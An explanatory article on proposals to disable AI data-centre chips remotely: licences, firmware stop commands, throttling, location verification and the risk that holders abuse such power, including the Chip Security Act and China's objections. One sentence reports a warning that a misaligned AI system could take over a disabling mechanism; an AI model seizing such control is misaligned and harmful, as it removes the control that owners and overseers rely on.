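# Abuse of the power to switch off AI hardware remotely

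## What remote disablement of AI chips is, and when its use is an abuse

Remote disablement means stopping or slowing a device from a distance without its owner's consent at that moment. People often call a built-in means of doing this a kill switch. For AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models in data centres, the idea comes mostly from export control. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but smugglers get some of them there anyway. A chip that someone could disable remotely would be worth much less to a smuggler. But training a leading AI model takes thousands of these chips, so anyone who can disable them also has some say over who develops AI. A government or a dominant company could use that power to hurt a competitor or extract a political concession.

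### AI chips, firmware and keys

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use "AI chip" to mean a high-end data-centre processor aimed at AI work, which excludes the graphics card in a gaming computer. They estimate that AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

A calculation from their figures shows why developers need so many chips. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. An H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for this kind of work, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and a real training run might get 30% of that. A single H100 would then need about 19 million hours, or a little over 2,100 years. Ten thousand of them would need about eleven weeks and, at $5.60 per chip per hour, would cost roughly $100 million to rent. A developer that loses a cluster of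 this size cannot replace it with office computers, or copy the missing chips as it could copy data or code. Sastry and colleagues think chips are attractive to regulators in large part because they are physical objects.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and governs how it runs. The manufacturer usually signs it by using a secret number, the signing key, to compute a code from the firmware file. The chip checks this code with a matching public key before running the firmware, and the check fails if anyone has altered even a single instruction. This stops hackers from running altered firmware, but it also stops the owner from changing the firmware on a chip he has paid for. Whoever has the signing key can still change it with an update, provided that the update gets onto the chip.

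Attestation lets an outsider check a chip's identity and what software it runs. Nvidia offers it to data centres as part of a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the server measures the chip's state, and the chip signs the measurements with certificates that trace back to Nvidia. A remote Nvidia service then compares the measurements with those expected from untampered firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The program on the server only reads data, so it cannot change the machine's settings.

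So attestation alone does not shut down a chip. Nor do the temperature and performance data that chips report. Sharma (2026), in the newspaper column *Kill switch*, explains that these data feed a policy or a piece of firmware, which carries out the shutdown. But somebody could make a shutdown conditional on attestation. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would prove to a regulator that they were operating legitimately, and would stop working if they could not.

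### Three ways to stop a machine

Many shutdowns fall outside the definition. A chip that overheats and switches off does not count, because no outsider decided to disable it. Wiping a stolen phone from another device does not count either if the owner gives the command. Nvidia's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* made a similar distinction between optional software that the user controls and a switch built into the hardware, which it likened to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The post concerned disabling without the user's "knowledge and consent", which is narrower than remote disablement as defined above. A buyer may know that a chip needs a licence, and may even have signed a contract that mentions it, but still object when the chip stops.

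The most direct method is a stop command. Someone sends a signed message, the firmware checks the signature, and the chip immediately halts or slows down. Each use is a decision made at a specific time, and logs, if kept, would identify who made it. The command also needs a network connection to reach the chip. Kellerman points out in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, an essay on chip tracking, that a hostile government could put its chips on private networks to disrupt location checks, which would also make it harder for a stop command to get through.

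An operating licence disables or slows a chip unless its authorisation is renewed. In the version that Sastry and colleagues sketch, a small processor on the chip holds a signed digital certificate, a regulator renews the authorisation periodically, and the chip's producer handles the administration. The holder of the switch can therefore disable a chip by doing nothing. Disconnecting the chip from the network does not prevent this, because the licence still expires. A holder who wants to harm a customer can do so by renewing the licence late.

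The remaining method is to withdraw a service that the device needs, without altering the device itself. A company that rents its chips from a cloud operator loses access to them if the operator closes its account. A company that owns its chips may still depend on the supplier for updates and support. Kellerman gives the example of the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States sells to its allies. The F-35 has no kill switch, despite rumours, but it needs constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data. A former US defence official told the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that all of these flow through the United States and can be stopped there. Closing a cloud account affects the customer within minutes, but the loss of updates may take months to matter, which gives the owner time to look for a substitute.

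The chip's designer controls the signing keys, and with them any stop command or licence built into the firmware. The cloud operator controls customer accounts and can close one without special hardware. A government can order either of them to act. Kellerman thinks that in wartime the US government could plausibly direct chip exporters to disable chips abroad, and Sharma imagines a chipmaker whose export-control obligations force it to switch off the semiconductors in a foreign defence system. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes a much milder step in this direction, an interim rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 to stop buyers in restricted countries from using data centres elsewhere to rent chips that they may not import. Under such a rule, companies turn customers away on a condition set by the state.

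The phrase "holder of the switch" therefore covers anyone who can decide that a device stops, whether by sending the command, refusing the licence or ordering someone else to do so. There will often be two holders at once. If a chip shuts down automatically on leaving an approved country, as some researchers have proposed, the holder is whoever wrote the list of countries. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious actors, or even a misaligned AI system, could take over a disabling mechanism. That would be a security failure, which is a separate problem from abuse by a lawful holder.

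### When use becomes abuse

The holder of a power to disable AI chips remotely abuses that power by using it for a purpose other than the one that justified it, or by using it without fair process. The justifying purpose is the one the holder gave when asking for the power, and a statute, licence condition or contract normally records it. Fair process means, at a minimum, that the chips' owner learns the reason for disabling them, has a chance to answer, and can take the matter to someone other than the holder.

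If a legislature creates a remote switch to enforce export controls, disabling smuggled chips is its intended use. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China. Smuggled chips can be hard to identify, however. According to Kellerman, one start-up showed that an H100 could estimate its own position from the response times of Google data centres, but only to within 500 kilometres. That is too imprecise to establish which country a chip is in when it is near a border, so a bad reading could lead the switch's holder to disable a firm's lawful data centre. If the firm had nobody to appeal to, the holder would have abused the power, even though its aim was proper.

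Whether a supplier abuses its power to disable chips when it uses it to collect an unpaid bill depends on why it has that power. If the supplier sells chips on credit, the contract lets it suspend them for non-payment, and it sends warnings first, suspending them may be harsh but is not an abuse. If it has a switch only because the law required one against smuggling, using it to collect the same debt is an abuse, because nobody granted the power for debt collection. This could plausibly happen. In a footnote to their licensing sketch, Sastry and colleagues remark that chip producers, as well as regulators, would benefit from such mechanisms, since producers could automatically enforce their own terms of service. They don't discuss this further, but a supplier writes its own terms and can usually change them, so the mechanism would give a private company an enforcement tool that it would otherwise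 have to seek from a court.

Disabling chips because the customer bought from a rival serves no accepted purpose, so it would be an abuse however careful the procedure. The abuse would be hard to prove, because no sensible supplier would give the real reason. It would cite a compliance review, a technical fault or a backlog of renewals, and an outsider would have to infer the motive from the timing and from how the supplier treated comparable customers who had not bought from rivals.

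The definition is weakest where the justifying purpose is vague. "National security" can cover a smuggled chip, a foreign laboratory that is catching up, and a domestic company that has annoyed the government. If that is the only purpose in the statute, almost any use will match it, and only a lack of fair process can mark a use as an abuse. Sastry and colleagues want both limits on the regulator's powers and procedural safeguards, preferably in statute. The limits would cover which controls a regulator may impose, on whom and with what information. The safeguards would be public consultation on rules, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors and review by courts.

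### Why a threat can be enough

Leverage is influence that comes from the ability to impose a loss, even if the loss never happens. Suppose a supplier makes a demand of a customer that owns 10,000 of its AI chips. At the rental price above, a month of idleness would waste about $40 million. If the owner thinks the chance of a shutdown is one in ten, and that giving in will remove it, giving in is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about $4 million. In general, the owner yields when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of a shutdown, *L* is the loss it would cause and *C* is the cost of complying. The real *L* is probably well above the rental value, because a delayed model earns nothing while competitors carry on. The supplier has spent nothing and still has a paying customer. Carrying out the threat would use up that advantage and alarm everyone else who owns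 the same chips.

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how states gain this kind of leverage. In many economic networks, a few hubs come to have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub and suitable domestic institutions can exploit it in two ways. It can gather information by monitoring what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or it can deny its adversaries access, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments.

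Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". He quotes Farrell and Newman's claim that control of hubs lets states compel policy changes and deter actions they dislike. The word "bargaining" is important because the most successful deterrence leaves no visible evidence.

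Kellerman applies the theory to chips and argues that America's hub is design. Factories in other countries make most of the chips, but American firms design them, and a feature included in the design reaches every buyer. Location tracking would then supply the panopticon and remote disablement the chokepoint, a combination Kellerman calls "an enormous transfer of power to one actor". Remote disablement would also reach further than older chokepoints, which cut off only future supply. In 2020, the United States barred foreign manufacturers that relied on American technology from supplying chips to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. Huawei lost future deliveries but kept the chips it already had. A remote switch would affect equipment that the customer had already bought, installed and built a business on, so the possible loss would grow with every purchase.

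This leverage has limits. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just market leadership, and he gives Nvidia's share of AI chips as one example that is large enough. Sastry and colleagues expect that denying chips to China will strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, and Kellerman concludes that the leverage would fade if China succeeded. Other states also control chokepoints. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, by Fishman's figure, so a government that switches off another country's chips has to expect retaliation. These limits weaken leverage over years, so they do little to help a laboratory whose training run is due to start next month.

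### Concentrated power, and the record so far

Sastry and his co-authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, broadly favour using chips to govern AI, which gives some weight to their doubts about doing so remotely. They call the enforcement mechanisms highly speculative and think that remote ones may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. They also warn about concentrating power. Control over computation is now fairly widely distributed, they observe, even though very few companies make the chips. Giving a central authority more say over large clusters would centralise control of an increasingly important economic and political resource. Powerful actors, including corporations, may then try to capture the regulator and use the state for their own ends. Sastry and his co-authors add that centralised power has historically entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent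 and produced bad economic decisions.

This argument draws on the general history of concentrated power, and none of the studies behind it concerns an off switch in a chip. According to a February 2024 assessment, computing providers did not seem to be using their position for political or ideological purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future".

As of early December 2026, no chipmaker has publicly acknowledged disabling deployed AI chips over an export violation. Sharma wrote on 22 November that no such admission by Nvidia, AMD or Intel was widely documented, and news from the following two weeks, though mostly about smuggling, also suggests there has been none. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to run Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their hardware (Martin,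 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia disclosed no penalty for noncompliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that says its business is lawful. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), US authorities opened a criminal investigation into the company in 2025, and by June of that year Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list. These measures target people and future sales, but they don't stop chips that are already installed from running.

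Nvidia says it cannot disable its chips remotely. It repeated in December 2025 that they have no kill switches, and TechSpot described the monitoring software as able to show that a chip is in a forbidden region but unable to deactivate it. The lack of public reports is only limited evidence that no company has disabled chips or threatened to, because a company that had quietly done so would have good reason to hide it, and a threat that worked would leave no public trace. But Nvidia's denial is unequivocal and public, and its customers would punish a false one.

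Evidence on how people use this kind of power therefore has to come from neighbouring fields, where someone did cut off trains, satellite terminals, cloud services or AI models. These cases have little in common on the surface, but asking the same four questions about each makes them comparable. Who held the power, given that the company that carried out the act may have been following orders? What triggered its use? What was its purpose, judged by its effects and timing as well as the stated reason? What recourse did the owner have, whether a warning, an appeal, a court, or a technician who could get the machine running again?

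## Proposed AI chips that stop working without a licence

Since early 2024, researchers have published several designs for AI chips that stop or slow down when an operating licence runs out. Most are intended first for export control. A chip that reached a forbidden buyer would use up its licence and become useless. The designs detail how a chip would check a licence, but contain much less about who could refuse one and on what grounds. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) leaves that out of scope, apart from a footnote that offers domestic regulators, or countries in an international agreement, as candidates. Yet all of these designs would give whoever issues the licences powers well beyond stopping smuggled chips.

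### One licence cycle

Petrie's proposed off-switch is a small circuit with a counter, which he calls the usage allowance. The counter is at zero when the chip powers on, and while it is at zero the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls. The circuit generates a random 128-bit number (a "nonce"), which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a message containing that number and sends back the signed message, which is the licence. The circuit checks the signature with a public key built into the chip, and checks that the number is the one it generated. If both are correct, it raises the allowance by a set amount. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero the circuit blocks that part of the chip again until another licence arrives.

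The random number ties each licence to a single request. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ numbers of that length, so the same one will practically never come up twice. An owner therefore cannot reuse an old licence and has to get new ones from the authority for as long as they want to use the chip.

How often a licence must be renewed depends on how much use it allows. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the example of a licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks of the timer that paces a chip's work. A data-centre chip runs through between 1.5 and 2 billion cycles a second, so this licence would last six to eight days of continuous use. If ten thousand H100s trained a model of GPT-4's size for eleven weeks, each chip would need about eleven of these licences. One calculation in the 2025 paper assumes two licences a day. At that rate, the same training run would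 need about 150 rounds of renewal, and the authority could refuse at any of them.

Petrie compares a chip that stops working without a licence to a dead man's switch, which triggers unless someone keeps preventing it. He chose this design because a stop command might never reach a smuggled chip.

### Why inaction is enough

Because a licensed chip stops by default, its owner has less protection in a dispute. If the authority threatened to send a stop command, the owner could ask a court to forbid it, and the chips would keep running while the judge considered the matter. If the authority doesn't answer a renewal request, the owner needs a court to order it to sign before the current licence runs out. With a weekly licence, that leaves a few days. The owner may also have no decision to challenge, because they can't tell whether an official has refused the request or left it in a queue.

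The unspent allowance gives the owner some notice, which a stop command would not, but the authority decides how much because it sets the size of the licence. Petrie's 2024 firmware design would also let regulators demand proof that an owner had used his earlier licences before they issued more, so that he could not build up a reserve. This makes sense against smugglers, but it also leaves lawful owners without that reserve when approvals stop.

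An authority could also refuse licences selectively, because each licence in that design is for a named chip. It could renew the licences of nine customers on time and let the tenth customer's lapse. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (Castro, 2024) illustrates the intended use with a scenario in which Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to an Indian technology company, which resells them to a Chinese firm or rents them to the Chinese military. Nvidia or the US government then withholds further licences. Because the chip cannot detect why a licence was withheld, the same step would work if the Indian company had done nothing wrong but had started buying from a competitor, or if Washington wanted an unrelated concession from New Delhi.

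### Adding conditions through firmware

One of the earliest proposals was *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It describes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would let the chip run only if it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence key periodically, much as a software company renews a product key. Either could refuse to renew it if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement, or if the user would not take part in a check required by law.

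The firmware requirement is at least as important as the licence. When someone finds a security flaw, users would have "no choice but to update". This is sensible, because a flaw in an old version would otherwise remain open for years, but a compulsory update can also impose new rules. CNAS presents this as an advantage, and asks what would happen if changes to export regulations could reach chips through a simple software update. The rules for using a chip could therefore change after a company had bought it. For chips already sold, the holder of the switch might add a duty to report which models the company trains, or exclude a class of customers. If a regulator consulted the public and gave reasons first, that would be ordinary regulation, good or bad. A condition imposed through a firmware release without those steps would fail the test of fair process, even if its aim was proper.

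CNAS also recommends building the features into chips before anyone needs them. Once leading chips have them, the mechanisms "need not be used immediately" and could allow a fast response to new threats. But a dormant switch has no settled purpose, and it is hard to accuse a government of misusing the switch if the government only explains what it is for years after it is installed.

Petrie's firmware design goes further in one respect, because it could work on chips that customers already own. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, and he estimated in April 2024 that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. If no law could compel owners to install the firmware, he suggests making installation a condition of favourable treatment in future export approvals, and perhaps of the chip's warranty. The updated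 chip would reject older firmware, so owners could not undo the update. Customers would therefore face pressure even before anyone used the switch, because they would be giving up control of chips they already owned to protect their access to future ones.

In that design, a regulator would decide who gets a licence, and the manufacturer might only distribute the licences from its servers. Petrie thinks manufacturers should probably not decide, because they have a conflict of interest, and gives the example of a company that grants licences too readily to avoid bad publicity. A manufacturer could also be too harsh with a customer it wanted to discipline. Even if the regulator decides, the manufacturer could take over that role, because it signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key and could replace the key in a later update. Petrie notes that moving from a plain on/off control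 to finer control over use would take only one more firmware update.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

RAND, an American research organisation, published its own scheme, "offline licensing", in 2024, written by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains its three parts: a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip when no valid licence is present.

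The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data sent to memory, among other things. The choice determines which users the licence restricts most. According to O'Gara and colleagues, traffic between chips is a sign that a model is being trained or run across many chips. A licence that ran down with that traffic would heavily restrict a company training a large model across thousands of chips, but would hardly affect one that used its chips singly. Whoever controlled the licences could therefore handicap the developers of the most advanced AI with a rule that formally applied to everybody.

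The throttle is also adjustable. It might restrict only one capability, such as memory transfers, or reduce all of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's version, a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its performance. At that speed the eleven-week run would take about 21 years, which for someone training a large model is the same as stopping. Such a low setting makes sense if the aim is to leave a smuggled chip just able to start up and request a licence.

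Milder slowing would be more useful for abuse. At 90% of normal speed, that run would take about eight and a half days longer and cost over $11 million more in rent at the earlier price. Chips in a large training run usually exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest, so slowing a few could delay all ten thousand. The owner might spend weeks looking for a fault in his own cooling or network before suspecting his supplier, whereas after a complete stop he would at least know that something had happened and roughly when. An independent test of a chip's speed would probably expose the slowing eventually, but a rival's new model could be on sale by then. None of the proposals recommends partial slowing to punish a lawful customer.

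The holder of the switch-off power can also apply pressure through licence terms. O'Gara and colleagues point out that smaller licences mean more frequent renewals, which has "costs and benefits from a governance perspective". Frequent renewal lets a regulator react faster to a theft, but it also lets the holder move one troublesome customer from monthly to daily licences. The customer loses no computing power, but now has one day's notice of a shutdown instead of thirty, and so has more reason to comply with the holder's next request.

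Intel On Demand was the closest thing to this scheme that customers could buy. Intel sold Xeon server processors, which are general-purpose chips rather than AI chips, with some specialised circuits turned off. Customers could pay to turn them on, either once for permanent activation or by usage. Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at Intel, said in HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) that customers often did not know when they bought a processor whether their software would use these circuits, so On Demand let them avoid paying for what they didn't need. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that critics objected that Intel seemed to be charging twice, because the circuits were already inside processors they had bought. Intel archived the programme's public code in November 2025, removed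 most of its documents, and appears to have abandoned it.

RAND cited On Demand as evidence that this kind of licensing can work commercially, and Ansari was still making the comparison in April 2026. On Demand supports the claim that the technology works, but it is now weak evidence that buyers won't accept such licensing. The evidence is weak because nobody knows how many customers refused because of the locks. Buyers would also lose far more under RAND's scheme, which would disable 99% of an unlicensed chip. An Intel customer without a licence lacked some extra features but still had a working processor.

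O'Gara and colleagues give an example of how a chip company might enforce its own terms of service, which Sastry and colleagues had mentioned only in passing. Nvidia's terms forbid customers to buy large numbers of its cheaper gaming chips and connect them for AI training, but some customers have done so anyway. O'Gara and colleagues write that chip companies might therefore gain from monitoring if it helps them divide up the market and restrict each product to its intended use. The limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021 are a partial precedent. Petrie mentions them because they had to distinguish mining from other work and were probably harder to build than a simple licence. Using a switch built for safety to protect a price difference would be an abuse for the same reason as using it to collect a debt.

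### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design would build the switch into the hardware as thousands of separate "security blocks" spread among a chip's computing circuits. Each block would run the licence cycle independently and control something small but essential, such as part of the circuitry that adds numbers or a junction that routes data left or right. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Using so many blocks is meant to make the lock hold even against a well-funded organisation with physical possession of the chip.

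The public key for checking licences is part of the circuit, so, unlike with firmware, neither the manufacturer nor a government could later replace it with another authority's key. But this also means that nobody could remove a bad authority. If the body with the private key fell under the control of a hostile government, or of a company with its own AI models to sell, every chip already made with the matching public key would still depend on that body. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage but wouldn't help the owners of the affected batch.

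The authority can also add conditions before it signs a licence, even though the hardware is fixed. The 2024 paper already suggests that applications might state the owner, purpose and location of the chips. An authority could then ask which models the applicant was training and for whom, or insist on a promise not to sell to certain customers, and the chip could not detect these demands. The blocks cannot slow a chip down, but an authority could produce much the same effect by sending licences late.

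Petrie mentions a later extension that would matter more than any of this. Licences might permit computation only for particular model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or approved workloads, and the blocks could keep a tamper-resistant record of the chip's activity. A regulator could then let a hospital's diagnostic model run while stopping a dangerous experiment, which is much better than switching off the whole data centre. But owners would need permission to run a given model, not just to own the chip. The authority could leave a company's chips working but refuse to license a model that threatened a rival it favoured, or a government could refuse a model whose answers it disliked.

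### If the authority fails or someone hacks it

Under a licence scheme, the authority that issues the licences must operate all the time. In the calculation mentioned above, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which makes two billion signed licences a day. A chip's allowance also returns to zero whenever it loses power, so a data centre recovering from a blackout could not resume work until it had obtained new licences.

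Losing every copy of the authority's private keys would be the worst accident, because it would permanently disable the chips that relied on them. Petrie therefore wants encrypted backups in several places. A network failure is less serious if licences last for days, because operators then have time to restore the connection or bring in licences by satellite link or on a physical storage device. Longer licences protect owners against failure and bullying, but they also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for longer. The designers leave this trade-off to policy, and it would be hard to contradict a key holder who claimed to be choosing short licences purely for security.

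A thief who stole the licensing keys could issue unlimited valid licences, so chips that should have stopped would keep running. The scheme would fail, but lawful owners would not be directly harmed. In the firmware version, theft of the manufacturer's signing key would be more dangerous to owners, because the thief could make altered firmware look genuine and include an instruction to halt. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to approve the use of a key, which would restrain a dishonest official as well as a hacker. He also acknowledges that design errors in the blocks could stop legitimate use, but thinks normal circuit testing can manage that risk.

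### How close the designs are to production

In April 2026 Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Embedded off-switches, remote disablement and licensing enforced by hardware were all rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. A cloud company's ability to suspend an account was rated "currently deployable". The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and Ansari notes that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

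CNAS had estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development. Ansari adds another four years, an estimate from the same researchers, for enough of the new chips to come into use. Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more, which from April 2026 means about 2032 to 2034. Petrie was much more optimistic, promising a firmware version within a year, but two years later Ansari found that the general approach still needed research.

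There has been at least one prototype of FlexHEG, a related device that would enforce agreed rules from inside a tamper-proof enclosure. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions a successful demonstration of an early version in November 2024, but adds that it was not ready for deployment and that no FlexHEG projects were then active. Ansari writes that nobody has fabricated FlexHEG or Petrie's off-switch, or tested either against physical attack, so the demonstration was presumably well short of a finished chip.

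These estimates are of how long it would take to build a system that can withstand determined attackers, but someone could abuse the power to switch off chips with a less secure one. A bank or an AI laboratory that bought its chips lawfully will not tamper with them, because it would risk its warranty, its supply of new chips and possibly prosecution. Ansari rates licensing built on commercially available security features as "near-term", requiring engineering but no fundamental research. A weak version might therefore give whoever controls it leverage over law-abiding customers several years before anyone had a version strong enough to stop smugglers.

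### The case for licences and the case for restraint

Proponents make a serious argument that governments could forbid fewer chip sales if chips could be cut off afterwards. CNAS considers today's export controls a blunt instrument because they must be broad to be effective, which costs American companies sales, encourages other countries to build supply chains without them and alienates partners. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a third country through which smugglers send chips to China. The United States could extend its controls to that country, or it could let sales continue and deactivate any chips that turned up in China. In a further report in December 2024, CNAS (2024) proposed getting chipmakers to cooperate by exempting hardware from new export restrictions if it contained a defined set of security features.

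Two countries might both prefer to limit dangerous AI development, but each will be tempted to press ahead if it suspects the other of cheating. O'Gara and colleagues also argue that chips that could not run without licences would make a promise to limit development easier to enforce and therefore easier to believe.

For a buyer in a country that the US government distrusts, a chip with a licence may well be better than no chip. But that depends on governments relaxing their export controls in return. O'Gara and colleagues themselves think that officials might need extremely high confidence before doing so, and would probably want several layers of defence anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes periodic authorisation by the compute provider, treats it as a supplement to export controls, not a complete replacement. Buyers could easily end up with both the old restrictions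 and chips that can be switched off remotely.

Some of the caution comes from people who helped develop the idea. Lennart Heim co-wrote RAND's licensing report and the study by Sastry and colleagues, which warns about concentrated power. Ansari reports that Heim, with Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, has also warned that intrusive controls on computing risk infringing civil liberties. That risk is a reason to reserve such controls for serious dangers, whether the regulator is domestic or foreign.

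Castro expects that even close US allies would find it hard to accept chips that the US government, or a chipmaker acting for it, could shut down. He points out that American officials have warned that Beijing might remotely disable Chinese-made cars and port cranes, and says they would be outraged by a foreign switch in their own data centres. He also expects the features to raise costs and push customers towards other suppliers. He made these predictions in March 2024 without evidence from buyers, but European politics has since moved in the direction he described. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, who said in June 2026 that one aim of new legislation was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. She was talking about technology in general, and a government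 that dislikes a foreign off-switch still has to find comparable chips elsewhere.

Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disablement political, and rates its political feasibility "speculative", the lowest grade on the scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states concerned and has no power to switch off a reactor remotely, so the comparison advocates often draw with it doesn't help their case.

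In a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives, suggested having chip owners check in periodically with an entity controlled by "the trusted democracies of the world", which would confirm that they were still allowed to run their chips. He thought this would certainly be necessary in countries with intermediate levels of trust. The arrangement would spread the power to disable chips among several governments, but the countries subject to it would have no share in that power. The bill he was describing would only order a study of such licences, and its firmer provisions concern chips that can prove where they are.

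## The US Chip Security Act, Nvidia's tracking software and China's objections

Shortly before the Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster wanted regulators to write two sets of rules, one to confirm that exported AI chips were where their export licences allowed them to be and one to prevent unlicensed chips from booting up. Congress has since taken up the tracking proposal and set aside the lock. Officials in China and some American cybersecurity specialists still expect tracking to lead to locking, and Beijing acted on that suspicion long before any such law was close to passing.

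### The bill of May 2025

The *Chip Security Act*, a bill that Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. Location verification means estimating where a chip is, usually from the time signals take to travel between it and servers at known locations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls but, according to TechSpot, had no information about where the chips were.

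A later stage of the bill went beyond tracking. Within a year, the Commerce and Defense Departments would study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The study's aims included any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate. If he judged a mechanism appropriate, he would have to require it on exported chips within another two years.

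Stopping a chip is one way of modifying its functionality, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. The Center left out a step, since the bill ordered only a study of the mechanism, but a favourable finding would have made it compulsory. The purpose clause was more troubling because it was vague enough to cover almost any use of a switch.

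### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

In the usual design, a server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. A quick reply means the chip is close to the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If *v* is that speed and *t* is the time between the server's request and the chip's reply, the chip is at most *v* × *t* / 2 from the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 500 kilometres away. Hainan, in the far south of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China. Even if the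 signal went by radio at 300,000 kilometres a second, the limit would be only 750 kilometres.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so he can make the chip look farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. To make it look nearer, he would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it on a decoy device near the server.

A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location. If the Singapore server had waited 25 milliseconds for a reply, the chip could have been anywhere within 2,500 kilometres, an area that includes Hainan but also Malaysia and Thailand. The chip might have been smuggled, or the delay might have come from a congested network or an indirect cable route. More servers help only if at least some of them get quick replies. Shutting down chips that fail this test would therefore disable some lawful ones because of bad connections.

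Estimates of the precision differ. Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS proposal for licensed chips, told Reuters that the method would identify the country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign arm of an American safety non-profit, puts the precision at about 50 miles. Proving that a chip is within 50 miles (80 kilometres) would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to compute its signature. Software can subtract typical delays to produce a finer estimate, but that estimate is not proof. A start-up achieved 500 kilometres with an H100, which corresponds to the 5-millisecond reply in the example.

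### China's accusation and Nvidia's reply

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, with less computing power than its best products so that it would stay within US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 but said in July that sales could resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" security risks in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

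The regulator gave little evidence in its public notice, which contained no test results, suspicious code or example of a chip that had stopped working. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and unnamed American AI experts who, according to the regulator, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Neither point shows that the H20 contained a switch. Nvidia could have had the technology without installing it in the H20, and Cotton's bill to require location tracking suggests that Nvidia's chips were not already reporting their locations to the US government.

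CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, overstated the bill in August when it reported that it included provisions for a remote kill switch. The closest provision was for a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. CGTN also cited a Reuters report about tracking devices in products from Dell and Supermicro. That report is better evidence that Americans were monitoring shipments, but a tracker on a server's circuit board can't stop the processor.

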